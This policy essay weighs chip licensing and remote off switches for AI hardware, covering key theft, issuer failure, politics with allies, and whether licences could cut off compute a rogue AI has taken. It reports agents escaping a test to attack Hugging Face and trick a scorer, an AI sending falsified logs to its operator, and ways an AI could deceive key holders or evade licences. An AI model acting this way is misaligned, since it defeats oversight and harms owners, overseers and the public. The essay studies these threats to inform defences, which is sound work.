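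The comparison still applies in that a government would hold keys to other people's machines and ask foreigners to trust it. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing suspicions that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. They suggest that rival countries design the security hardware together and justify each choice to one another.

Inspectors could also take finished devices apart to look for hidden changes. If someone slipped in 1,000 altered devices and inspectors examined one in every 1,000 devices, they would have a 63% chance of examining at least one altered device.

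Blaze's discovery should concern supporters of the switch as well as its opponents. The Clipper Chip failed partly because users could get around its control, and a hastily designed licence could fail in the same way and still have all its drawbacks.

### Stolen keys and silent issuers

Someone who stole the licence-signing key could unlock every chip that trusted it. They could not use the key to switch chips off, because a chip stops only when valid licences fail to arrive. Hackers could therefore use smuggled chips without restriction, which would weaken export controls but would not shut down a hospital's chips.

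The firmware-signing key is more dangerous, since someone who stole it could sign firmware that disabled chips or ignored licences. Nvidia already has to guard a key of this kind. In 2022 a hacking group leaked two of Nvidia's certificates for signing Windows software, and criminals used them to make malware look like the company's own. Those certificates did not control GPU firmware, but the theft shows that a sophisticated company can fail to protect its signing credentials.

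Petrie's 2025 design would build the public key permanently into the circuit so that nobody could replace it with their own. If the matching private key were stolen, the issuer couldn't replace the public key either, and the affected chips would stay unlocked for the rest of their lives. Petrie suggests threshold signing, dedicated security modules and a different key for each batch of chips. With 100 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 1% of the chips, but a thief might get every key if the issuer stored them all in the same place.

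Destroying the key would be worse for lawful owners, because nobody could issue another licence and every chip that depended on the key would stop for good once its allowance ran out. Petrie recommends encrypted backups in several countries, although each backup gives a thief another target. Splitting the key into shares is better, because a three-of-five scheme still works if any two shares are lost.

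An issuer could also fail through an ordinary mistake. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted hospitals, banks and airlines. The company withdrew the update in little more than an hour, but staff had to repair many machines by hand. If a licensing service failed, chips would stop working only as their licences ran out, and most would recover when renewals resumed, but the failure could cut off lawful customers in many countries at once.

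Gradual throttling would soften this. Suppose a chip ran at half speed for a week after its licence expired and then stopped. A hospital's AI service would slow down, its staff would notice, and they would have a week to fix the problem or move to another system. A smuggler or rogue AI would get the same extra week, enough for three and a half days of full-speed work. With a seven-day licence, the maximum work a chip could do after being refused renewal would rise by half.

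Officials could instead exempt hospitals and banks from licensing. Nobody could then switch off the exempt chips, so smugglers and rogue AIs would especially want them.

### Allies and customers

A government with a switch could use it as a threat. In the opinion column *Kill switch*, Sharma (2026) imagines a chipmaker having to switch off the chips in another country's defence system to comply with export rules. He also notes that there is no widely documented case of a company such as Nvidia, AMD or Intel admitting that it had remotely disabled chips over an export violation. The concern is about what governments might do, but the 15% deal shows that Washington has already used permission to sell chips as a bargaining tool.

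Threshold signing protects allies only if the key holders would act independently. CNAS notes that a few allied countries cover the supply chain for the most advanced chips, and says the United States would need to consult Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan. Those countries could make sure every new chip had a switch. They would be a weaker safeguard as key holders, because they all rely on the United States for their defence and might follow its lead in a crisis. Buyers such as Malaysia and India would have no vote.

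Involving a rival bloc would give a stronger guarantee. Aarne and Petrie describe a device that passes all data through two security processors, one made by each bloc, and locks if their outputs differ. A back door in one processor would then be useless on its own. They suggest that duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the package, which would be affordable.

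But the same design would let either bloc lock the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger if one bloc builds the security processor for the other's chips, since a deliberate flaw in the licence mechanism could restrict those chips. Mutual vulnerability might discourage both sides from trying this, but it also means a mistake would affect both sides' chips.

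Buyers who distrust these arrangements can buy other chips, and China has already urged its companies to do so. By 12 August 2025, less than two weeks after the summons, Chinese authorities had sent firms notices discouraging use of the H20, especially for government and security work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). China had also used security concerns against an American chipmaker in May 2023, when the memory maker Micron failed a Chinese cybersecurity review and some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products.

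Huang has argued that limiting Nvidia's sales only helps Chinese companies such as Huawei. In October 2025 he said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. Investors have been keen on Chinese alternatives to Nvidia. Shares in the GPU designer Moore Threads rose 500% when they began trading in December 2025, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025).

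These figures show how China responded to limits on sales and to suspicion of tracking. They are only indirect evidence about the cost of an off switch, because no country has yet had to decide whether to buy chips with a licence check. China also wants its own chip industry for other reasons, and might have discouraged purchases of American chips anyway. Buyers outside China have few alternatives for now because Huawei's output is small.

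The CAIS Action Fund argues that location checks would help to keep buyers, because officials who can't tell where chips are have to ban sales to whole regions, which drives buyers away more surely than a check would. CNAS uses the same logic in its case for licences. That logic holds for buyers who could not otherwise get the chips, but buyers who can already get American chips without a switch would see only the new risk.

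### Keeping the issuer ignorant

Designers could make a switch more acceptable by limiting what its holder learns. Petrie and colleagues say a flexHEG chip should never contact anyone without its owner's permission. Owners could review whatever leaves the device and compile the updates themselves from public code. A rule the chip enforces locally would need no reports. Petrie and colleagues argue that this is gentler than what governments could do without it, such as allowing only licensed cloud companies to buy AI chips and making them monitor their customers.

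A usage licence would reveal a little more. If it limited clock cycles, the issuer could tell from the timing of requests how heavily an owner uses each chip, even without seeing the work. An owner could hide this by requesting licences on a fixed schedule, but would then build up unused ones.

An issuer that sees only a chip's identity and a random number can't tell a bank from an intruder using the bank's account. To refuse the intruder, it would need information about customers and their work that buyers don't want to share. I think it's better to leave that information with the cloud company and have it report suspicious use, but this relies on the company noticing it.

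### What a capable AI changes

A smuggler would benefit if the issuer kept signing for some chips. A rogue AI might benefit from that too, and also if the issuer stopped signing for everyone else's chips.

To keep its own chips running, the AI could steal keys, break into the software that approves renewals, or pose as an ordinary customer. It could also deceive the people who hold the keys, for instance by impersonating a colleague or falsely claiming that a hospital urgently needs licences. Threshold signing helps because the AI would have to fool several people in different organisations.

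That help depends on the holders failing independently, as the table above assumed. Suppose all five used the same signing software, and an attacker had a 1% chance of finding a flaw in it in a given year. The chance of a successful attack on a three-of-five scheme would rise from about 0.1% to 1.1%. Five holders who relied on the same AI assistant to check requests would share a similar weakness, particularly if the assistant was the system they were trying to control. Using separate software and requiring holders to confirm unusual requests in person would slow the holders down somewhat but protect against much of this.

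A rogue AI could stop other people's chips without stealing anything. It could flood the licensing service with traffic, delete the keys, or persuade enough key holders that a group of lawful customers was dangerous. If each license needs approval from three of five key holders, three wrongful refusals would be enough to block it.

An attack that stopped the issuer from renewing licences would leave defenders especially exposed. Security teams might be using AI on licensed chips to find the intruder and repair the flaws it was exploiting, and they would lose those chips when their licences ran out. The rogue AI might meanwhile be running on older chips that never needed a licence, so the attack would not affect it. The issuer could even lose its own ability to renew licences if the software it used to check renewals ran on chips that needed them.

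Governments could reduce this danger by giving defenders a reserve of long licences and keeping the issuer's systems off licensed chips. They could also require more holders to agree to refuse renewals to a whole country or industry than to refuse them to one server. Chips could enforce this rule by accepting a second, emergency licence, which a smaller group of holders could sign for large groups of chips when normal renewals failed. But that smaller group would become the easiest target for an AI trying to keep its own chips running.

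## Would these controls cut off compute a rogue AI has acquired?

Whether chip controls would stop a rogue AI depends mainly on who owns the chips it is using. A data-centre operator can already switch off its own machines, so a usage licence matters only when the operator refuses, has lost control of the machines to the AI, or has disappeared. Even then, someone has to identify the chips the AI is using before the issuer can refuse to renew their licences.

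### What AI systems have done so far

Until recently, fears of an AI acquiring its own compute (computing power) were based on scenarios. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (Clymer, Wijk and Barnes, 2024), written for METR, which tests what AI systems can do unaided, describes one. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, cites it among the scenarios in which an AI copies itself across the internet and coordinates the copies. A threat model explains how harm could happen, but is not evidence that any system can cause it.

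In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested some of the necessary skills in *RepliBench*. The best model succeeded more than half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, but in only nine groups on the hardest versions. Models could start up rented cloud servers, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that some sellers require and to set up lasting copies of themselves. Those models are now more than 18 months old, so their failures are poor evidence about current ones.

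The clearest real case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on difficult cybersecurity problems. Agents, copies of the models working on their own, broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found 1,200 agents exchanging messages on an improvised board. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it.

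The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. On 20 July, a week after the peak ended, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

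The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can break into another organisation's computers without their operator noticing for days. It is weaker evidence that they could keep running there after their developer shut them down. To do that, a rogue AI would have to copy its model's weights to outside machines and run the model on them. Forlini describes agents stealing data and seeking deeper access, but doesn't describe them doing this.

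### Owners who only need to be told

The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran in OpenAI's own research environment, and none of the proposed chip controls would have stopped them. A location check would have found the chips where they were supposed to be. Attestation would have shown genuine chips with approved firmware, and a check on the weights would have passed because OpenAI had loaded the models itself. OpenAI would have held valid licences. If an issuer had refused to renew seven-day licences on 20 July, the chips could have kept running until 27 July, whereas OpenAI could pause the agents as soon as it knew about the attack.

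Developers can stop an AI faster if they notice dangerous behavior sooner. Under OpenAI's new procedure, software monitors the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff to apparent danger. Staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence that the system works, because OpenAI designed it after studying the incident.

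Other monitoring results are less encouraging. Anthropic tested its monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. According to Axios, the monitoring missed half of the attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight in all ten. METR then spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which the company has fixed. If an attack goes unnoticed, an issuer has no reason to refuse a licence.

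A developer might know about the problem and still refuse to act. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them, according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. A licence would be a backup if a developer refused to use that ability. But a government may not need the backup for an American developer it can find and fine.

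If an AI rents its computing, the cloud company can suspend the account within minutes. Software companies already sell narrower tools, such as one from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, one agent or a whole company account, and that blocks the credentials the agent needs. A usage licence is less precise because the chip stops when the licence runs out, regardless of who is using it, and by then the cloud company may have assigned the chip to another customer.

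The cloud company has to work out which customer is the AI, and chip controls do little to help. One server is enough to run many large models. At an assumed $2.50 per GPU-hour, an eight-GPU server would cost $480 a day, which would not stand out among a large company's bills. Commerce's November rule on rented computing concerns Chinese companies and far larger amounts of computing, so it would not catch an AI renting eight GPUs under an American name. If one cloud company suspended the AI's account, other cloud companies would need to know why before the AI rented from them.

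The lawful owners of machines the AI has broken into can disconnect them. Security companies also sell tools for stopping rogue agents. CrowdStrike's tool terminates an agent, stops it from restarting and cuts off its network access, according to Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents*. Ariel Parnes, co-founder of the security company Mitiga, told Cybernews that stopping an agent is easier than knowing which one to stop in time.

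*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a piece for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, lists questions for officials facing this problem: where the incident comes from, what the least disruptive way to halt it is, who controls that mechanism, how to reach them, and how to confirm that it worked. The source of an attack was also a pressing question in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, an exercise in which participants acted as US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

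Licensing could help investigators reach the owners of the machines a rogue AI is using. If they traced an AI to 500 machines belonging to 300 organisations in 20 countries, they would have to find someone with authority at each organisation, perhaps at a weekend. A licence issuer with a register of chips would already know whom to contact, and could refuse all 500 renewals at once if nobody answered. Most of this benefit comes from the register, which governments could set up without putting a switch in the chip.

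### Owners who refuse or have vanished

If a rogue AI gets its compute through a front company, the staff may be working for the AI, knowingly or not. Nobody inside will switch off the chips, so police have to find the building and get permission to enter. Detection could take a long time. Nvidia took about two years to put Megaspeed on its no-sale list, even though Megaspeed was a real company with tens of thousands of chips and was not a front for an AI.

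A location check would catch a front company only if it moved its chips to a forbidden country. A licence is more useful because the company has to keep renewing it, which gives the issuer repeated chances to investigate who controls the company. If the issuer becomes suspicious, it can refuse to renew the licence without entering the building where the chips are kept.

It is hard to stop a data centre by cutting off its electricity. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a report from Brown University, lists six steps for stopping an AI that has escaped its operator. The first four, starting with the mildest, are noticing the AI, revoking its credentials, shutting down the model, and shutting down the data centre. Officials could then order network companies to disconnect the site and, as a last resort, have the utility cut its power. The report concludes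 that US officials could not lawfully cut the power quickly. Even if they could, data centres have their own generators and batteries, which kept sites running in two recent events when the grid connection failed.

An expired licence stops a chip even if the data centre has backup power. The issuer can let a licence expire by declining to sign a new one, so officials would not need a court order against a utility or data-centre operator. The law would have to give the issuer that right in advance, and an owner could still sue to have its licence renewed.

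Colgan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a firm that adapts a leading AI model for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented capacity. The model's developer has no control over the adapted version. The AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends its own operator falsified logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The firm could switch off the machines if it believed the investigators. If it didn't, a seven-day licence would limit the delay in shutting the AI down.

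A company or government might also shelter the AI deliberately, for money or military advantage. A company's own government could force it to stop, but no outside authority can order a state to shut the AI down. Refusing a licence may then be the only way to stop the state's American chips without sabotage or force. The switch would matter most in this case, but a state would also have the most resources to defeat the controls. Breaking the controls on the single server that a running copy needs would probably cost a state very little. It could also use chips without the controls, such as Huawei's.

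The table assumes that the chips have seven-day licences and that the controls work. The times for owners are rough judgements.

| How the AI gets its compute | Who can already stop it | What must someone detect first? | What the controls add | Time to stop it after detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on its developer's machines | The developer | That the AI is misbehaving | Almost nothing, unless the developer refuses to act | Minutes to hours; up to 7 days by licence |
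| Rents from a cloud company | The cloud company | Which account belongs to the AI | Little | Minutes to hours; up to 7 days by licence |
| Breaks into machines | Their lawful owners | Which machines it is using | A list of approved models may reveal it, and a register helps to reach owners | Hours to days; up to 7 days by licence |
| Obtains chips through people or a front company | Police, with legal authority to enter | Who controls the company and where its chips are | Location checks if the chips move; refusal without entering the site | As long as the legal process takes; up to 7 days by licence |
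| Is sheltered by a company or state | The company's government; no outside authority if the host is a state | Who is sheltering it and which chips it uses | Possibly the only peaceful way to stop the chips | Up to 7 days by licence, if the host can't defeat it |

### How detection time limits the AI's size

An AI might keep gaining machines while investigators shut others down. If it gains them at a steady rate, the number it holds settles at:

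machines in use = machines gained per day × average days each one keeps working

Suppose an AI gains ten servers a day, and investigators take 30 days on average to find each one. If owners shut down their servers immediately, the AI will hold about 300. If every owner refuses and the issuer has to wait for seven-day licences to expire, each server will last 3.5 days longer on average, and the AI will hold about 335. If neither owners nor licences stopped the servers, the number would keep growing by ten a day.

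Licences therefore cap the number of servers a rogue AI can hold, provided that somebody keeps finding them. Faster detection lowers the cap much more than shorter licences do. With seven-day licences and uncooperative owners, an AI would hold about 335 servers if investigators took 30 days to find each one, and about 65 if they took three days. One-day licences would reduce those numbers to about 305 and 35.

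### Running a copy and training a successor

An escaped AI that only wanted to keep running would need far less hardware than one that wanted to train a more capable successor.

Running a model mainly requires enough memory to hold its weights. A model with a trillion weights (also called parameters), stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. With 141 gigabytes of memory on each chip, as on Nvidia's H200, that comes to 7.1 chips, so eight are enough and leave some working space. A training run needs sustained arithmetic:

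chips = total FLOP ÷ (speed of each chip × length of the run)

A training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days would need about 165,000 chips, at the effective 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second per chip used earlier. That is about 20,000 times as many as one running copy uses. Smaller improvements, such as further training of an existing model, fall between these extremes. The middle column of the table assumes a thousandth of the full run's FLOP.

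| | Running one copy | Small improvement run | Training a successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing needed | Mostly memory | 5 × 10²³ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Chips, for runs of 100 days | 8 | 165 | 165,000 |
| Eight-GPU servers | 1 | 21 | about 20,700 |
| Power drawn by the chips alone, at 700 watts each | 5.6 kilowatts | 116 kilowatts | 116 megawatts |

Licences could stop the large training run much more easily than a running copy of the AI. The run takes 100 days, so with seven-day licences the issuer could be sure of stopping it by refusing renewal at any point in the first 93 days. With 30-day licences, the issuer would have to refuse within the first 70. Investigators could also detect the run much more easily, because few sites in the world can supply 116 megawatts to a single job.

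But the run's size also makes the licence less necessary. Five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and they would notice if someone took 165,000 of their chips. A company that wanted to stop the run would do so without waiting for a licence to expire. The licence would help if a company with that many American chips were sheltering the AI.

These controls would not help if the host had a large site full of chips outside US control. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, for example, could complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run in about 200 days at best.

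To cut off one running copy, the licence issuer would have to find the eight chips it runs on among tens of millions, including older chips that would never need a licence. Colgan and colleagues similarly argue that the data centres that could run a dangerous system are smaller, less visible and more numerous than those that could train one. The issuer would also have to find every copy. If investigators had a 95% chance of finding each of 100 copies, independently of the others, the chance of finding them all would be 0.6%, and about five would remain on average. To stop a training run, they would only have to make enough of its hardware unavailable.

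An AI could improve without a large training run. A run on 165 chips would fit in 21 servers, a number that many ordinary customers rent. The AI could also write better software for itself or find more efficient training methods. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats chips as the main point where governments can intervene, but notes that governments may also need to restrict research into better algorithms. It adds that once someone has trained a dangerous system, controls on training matter less and governments have to concentrate on where the system runs.

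### Refusing some chips or all of them

If a licence issuer knew which chips an AI was using, it could refuse licences for only those chips. This is the least disruptive use of a licence, but it depends on accurate detection. Suppose the AI is running on 1,000 of a million licensed servers, and a test correctly flags 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The test would flag 990 servers that were running the AI and 9,990 that weren't. If the issuer refused licences for every flagged server, it would shut down about ten lawfully used servers for each one the AI was using, and the AI would still have ten servers.

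Checking flagged servers first would spare most lawful users. If licences normally lasted seven days, the issuer could renew a suspect server's licence one day at a time while an investigator contacted the owner. But a chip could keep using a seven-day licence it already held unless the issuer reduced that allowance before it expired.

The issuer could instead refuse to renew any licence, which it could do without knowing where the AI was. All licensed chips would stop within seven days, including those used by hospitals, banks and the people searching for the AI. Feldgoise and colleagues warn that broader interventions cause more collateral damage, though they accept that a serious enough incident may justify one.

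Refusing all licences would still leave the AI any chips that don't need one. Suppose the licence rule began in January 2027 and applied only to new chips. If total computing power grew to 2.6 times its starting level in 2027, refusing all licences at the end of the year would stop the equivalent of about 83 million H100s and leave about 52 million working, or 38% of the total. If ten copies of the AI were placed at random, in proportion to computing power, there would be a 99% chance that at least one was on a chip that didn't need a licence. An AI that expected the refusal would choose those chips deliberately.

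At the same growth rate, and ignoring Huawei, only about 6% of computing power would be unlicensed by the end of 2029. Even then, if an AI had ten copies on randomly chosen machines, there would be about a 45% chance that at least one survived. With 100 copies, at least one would almost certainly survive. A blanket refusal is therefore a poor way to eradicate an AI that is already running on scattered machines.

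Refusing renewals makes more sense against training. Officials could refuse them only for chips in large clusters, which would halt big training runs everywhere while leaving smaller servers working. Most hospitals and small companies would lose nothing directly, but a cloud company that served customers from a large cluster would need an exemption, and someone would have to check that it was not also training. Officials could act if they thought a rogue AI might be training somewhere, even if they didn't know which run belonged to it.

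### RAND's alternatives to a licence

Vermeer examined what the United States could do if a rogue AI had spread worldwide and threatened catastrophe. He chose options with global reach that one country could in principle carry out quickly. He left out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, and mentioned hardware-based options only as a subject for future work.

The most extreme option is to detonate nuclear weapons at high altitude, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 detonations to cover the contiguous United States with a strong pulse, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A windowless building with metal siding would weaken the pulse tenfold, which might protect the most important data centres. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the detonations for the start of a war.

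Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would be hard to achieve. Vermeer considered disrupting the systems that route traffic and translate web addresses, and physically disconnecting exchange points and undersea cables. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, over 600 active or planned cables, and many private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic, but a capable AI might find other routes. A shutdown would at best stop the AI from spreading and coordinating, and people would still have to remove it from each machine without using the internet.

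Vermeer's remaining option is to release other AI software. Some programs could compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and others could find and delete its copies. He thinks these tools are relatively more likely to work than the other two options but calls them highly speculative. A program designed to delete the rogue AI might be too limited to beat it if kept under tight human control, and one with fewer restrictions could become a second rogue AI.

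Compared with these options, withholding licences would do little physical damage and could be reversed by issuing new ones. But it would be less useful at short notice, because governments would have to build licensing into chips years before the crisis. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be effective and that countries should plan together in advance. That advice fits a licensing scheme better than a last-minute response.

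The measures could also interfere with one another. If a government shut down the internet, lawful owners could not renew their licences in the usual way, and most licensed chips would stop within a week, while an AI on unlicensed chips would keep running. Any plan that combined the two would need to include longer licences, issued beforehand to the people expected to deal with the emergency.

### The case for a worldwide off switch, and the doubts

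*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) proposes an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt advanced AI development worldwide on demand, which is much more than a way to refuse a few chips. The paper favours an eventual moratorium until researchers can show that progress is safe. But it argues that even people who oppose a moratorium should want the ability to halt development, which would also help governments enforce narrower restrictions for national security.

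The argument for the switch is strongest if officials use it before a rogue AI escapes. They would halt large training runs at known sites, where licences work best, so the AI that might have gone rogue would not exist and they would not have to find or outwit it. Governments that wait for clear evidence of danger before building the switch may not have time to build it.

Sceptics doubt that a switch could be ready in time. Controls built into new circuits might not be widespread until between 2032 and 2035. According to Cybernews, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recently predicted that large groups of rogue agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet in the next six months to a year. This is one executive's forecast, but even if it took several times longer, there would be too little time for new circuits to spread.

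An AI might also improve faster than an issuer could respond. If better methods cut the 100-day training run to ten days on the same chips, an issuer using seven-day licences would have to start refusing renewals within the first three days to be certain of stopping the run. With one-day licences, it would have nine days. But if the AI could complete a useful run in a few hours, no practical licence term would be short enough.

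Another objection is that a running AI would be spread across too many machines to stop. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI can move to other machines faster than people can detect it and order a shutdown. In IT Brew, Jason Rebholz, head of the security company Evoke Security, calls a universal off switch "near impossible to implement today" and compares it to shutting down the internet globally.

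Whether the controls would work depends largely on what the AI wants to do with its compute. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, describes an AI that decides designing a successor is too dangerous, because it can't be sure the successor would share its goals. Instead, it escapes and tries to secure its own survival. Such an AI would never need 165,000 chips in one place, so the sceptics' objection that compute could be spread thinly would apply in full. An AI that did try to train a successor would need large sites, so the advocates' switch would be much more likely to stop it.

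A firmware licence could partly answer the objection about time, because the largest owners could install one on their existing chips within months. But these owners are the most likely to switch off a dangerous AI if told about it, while front companies and hostile states could refuse the update.
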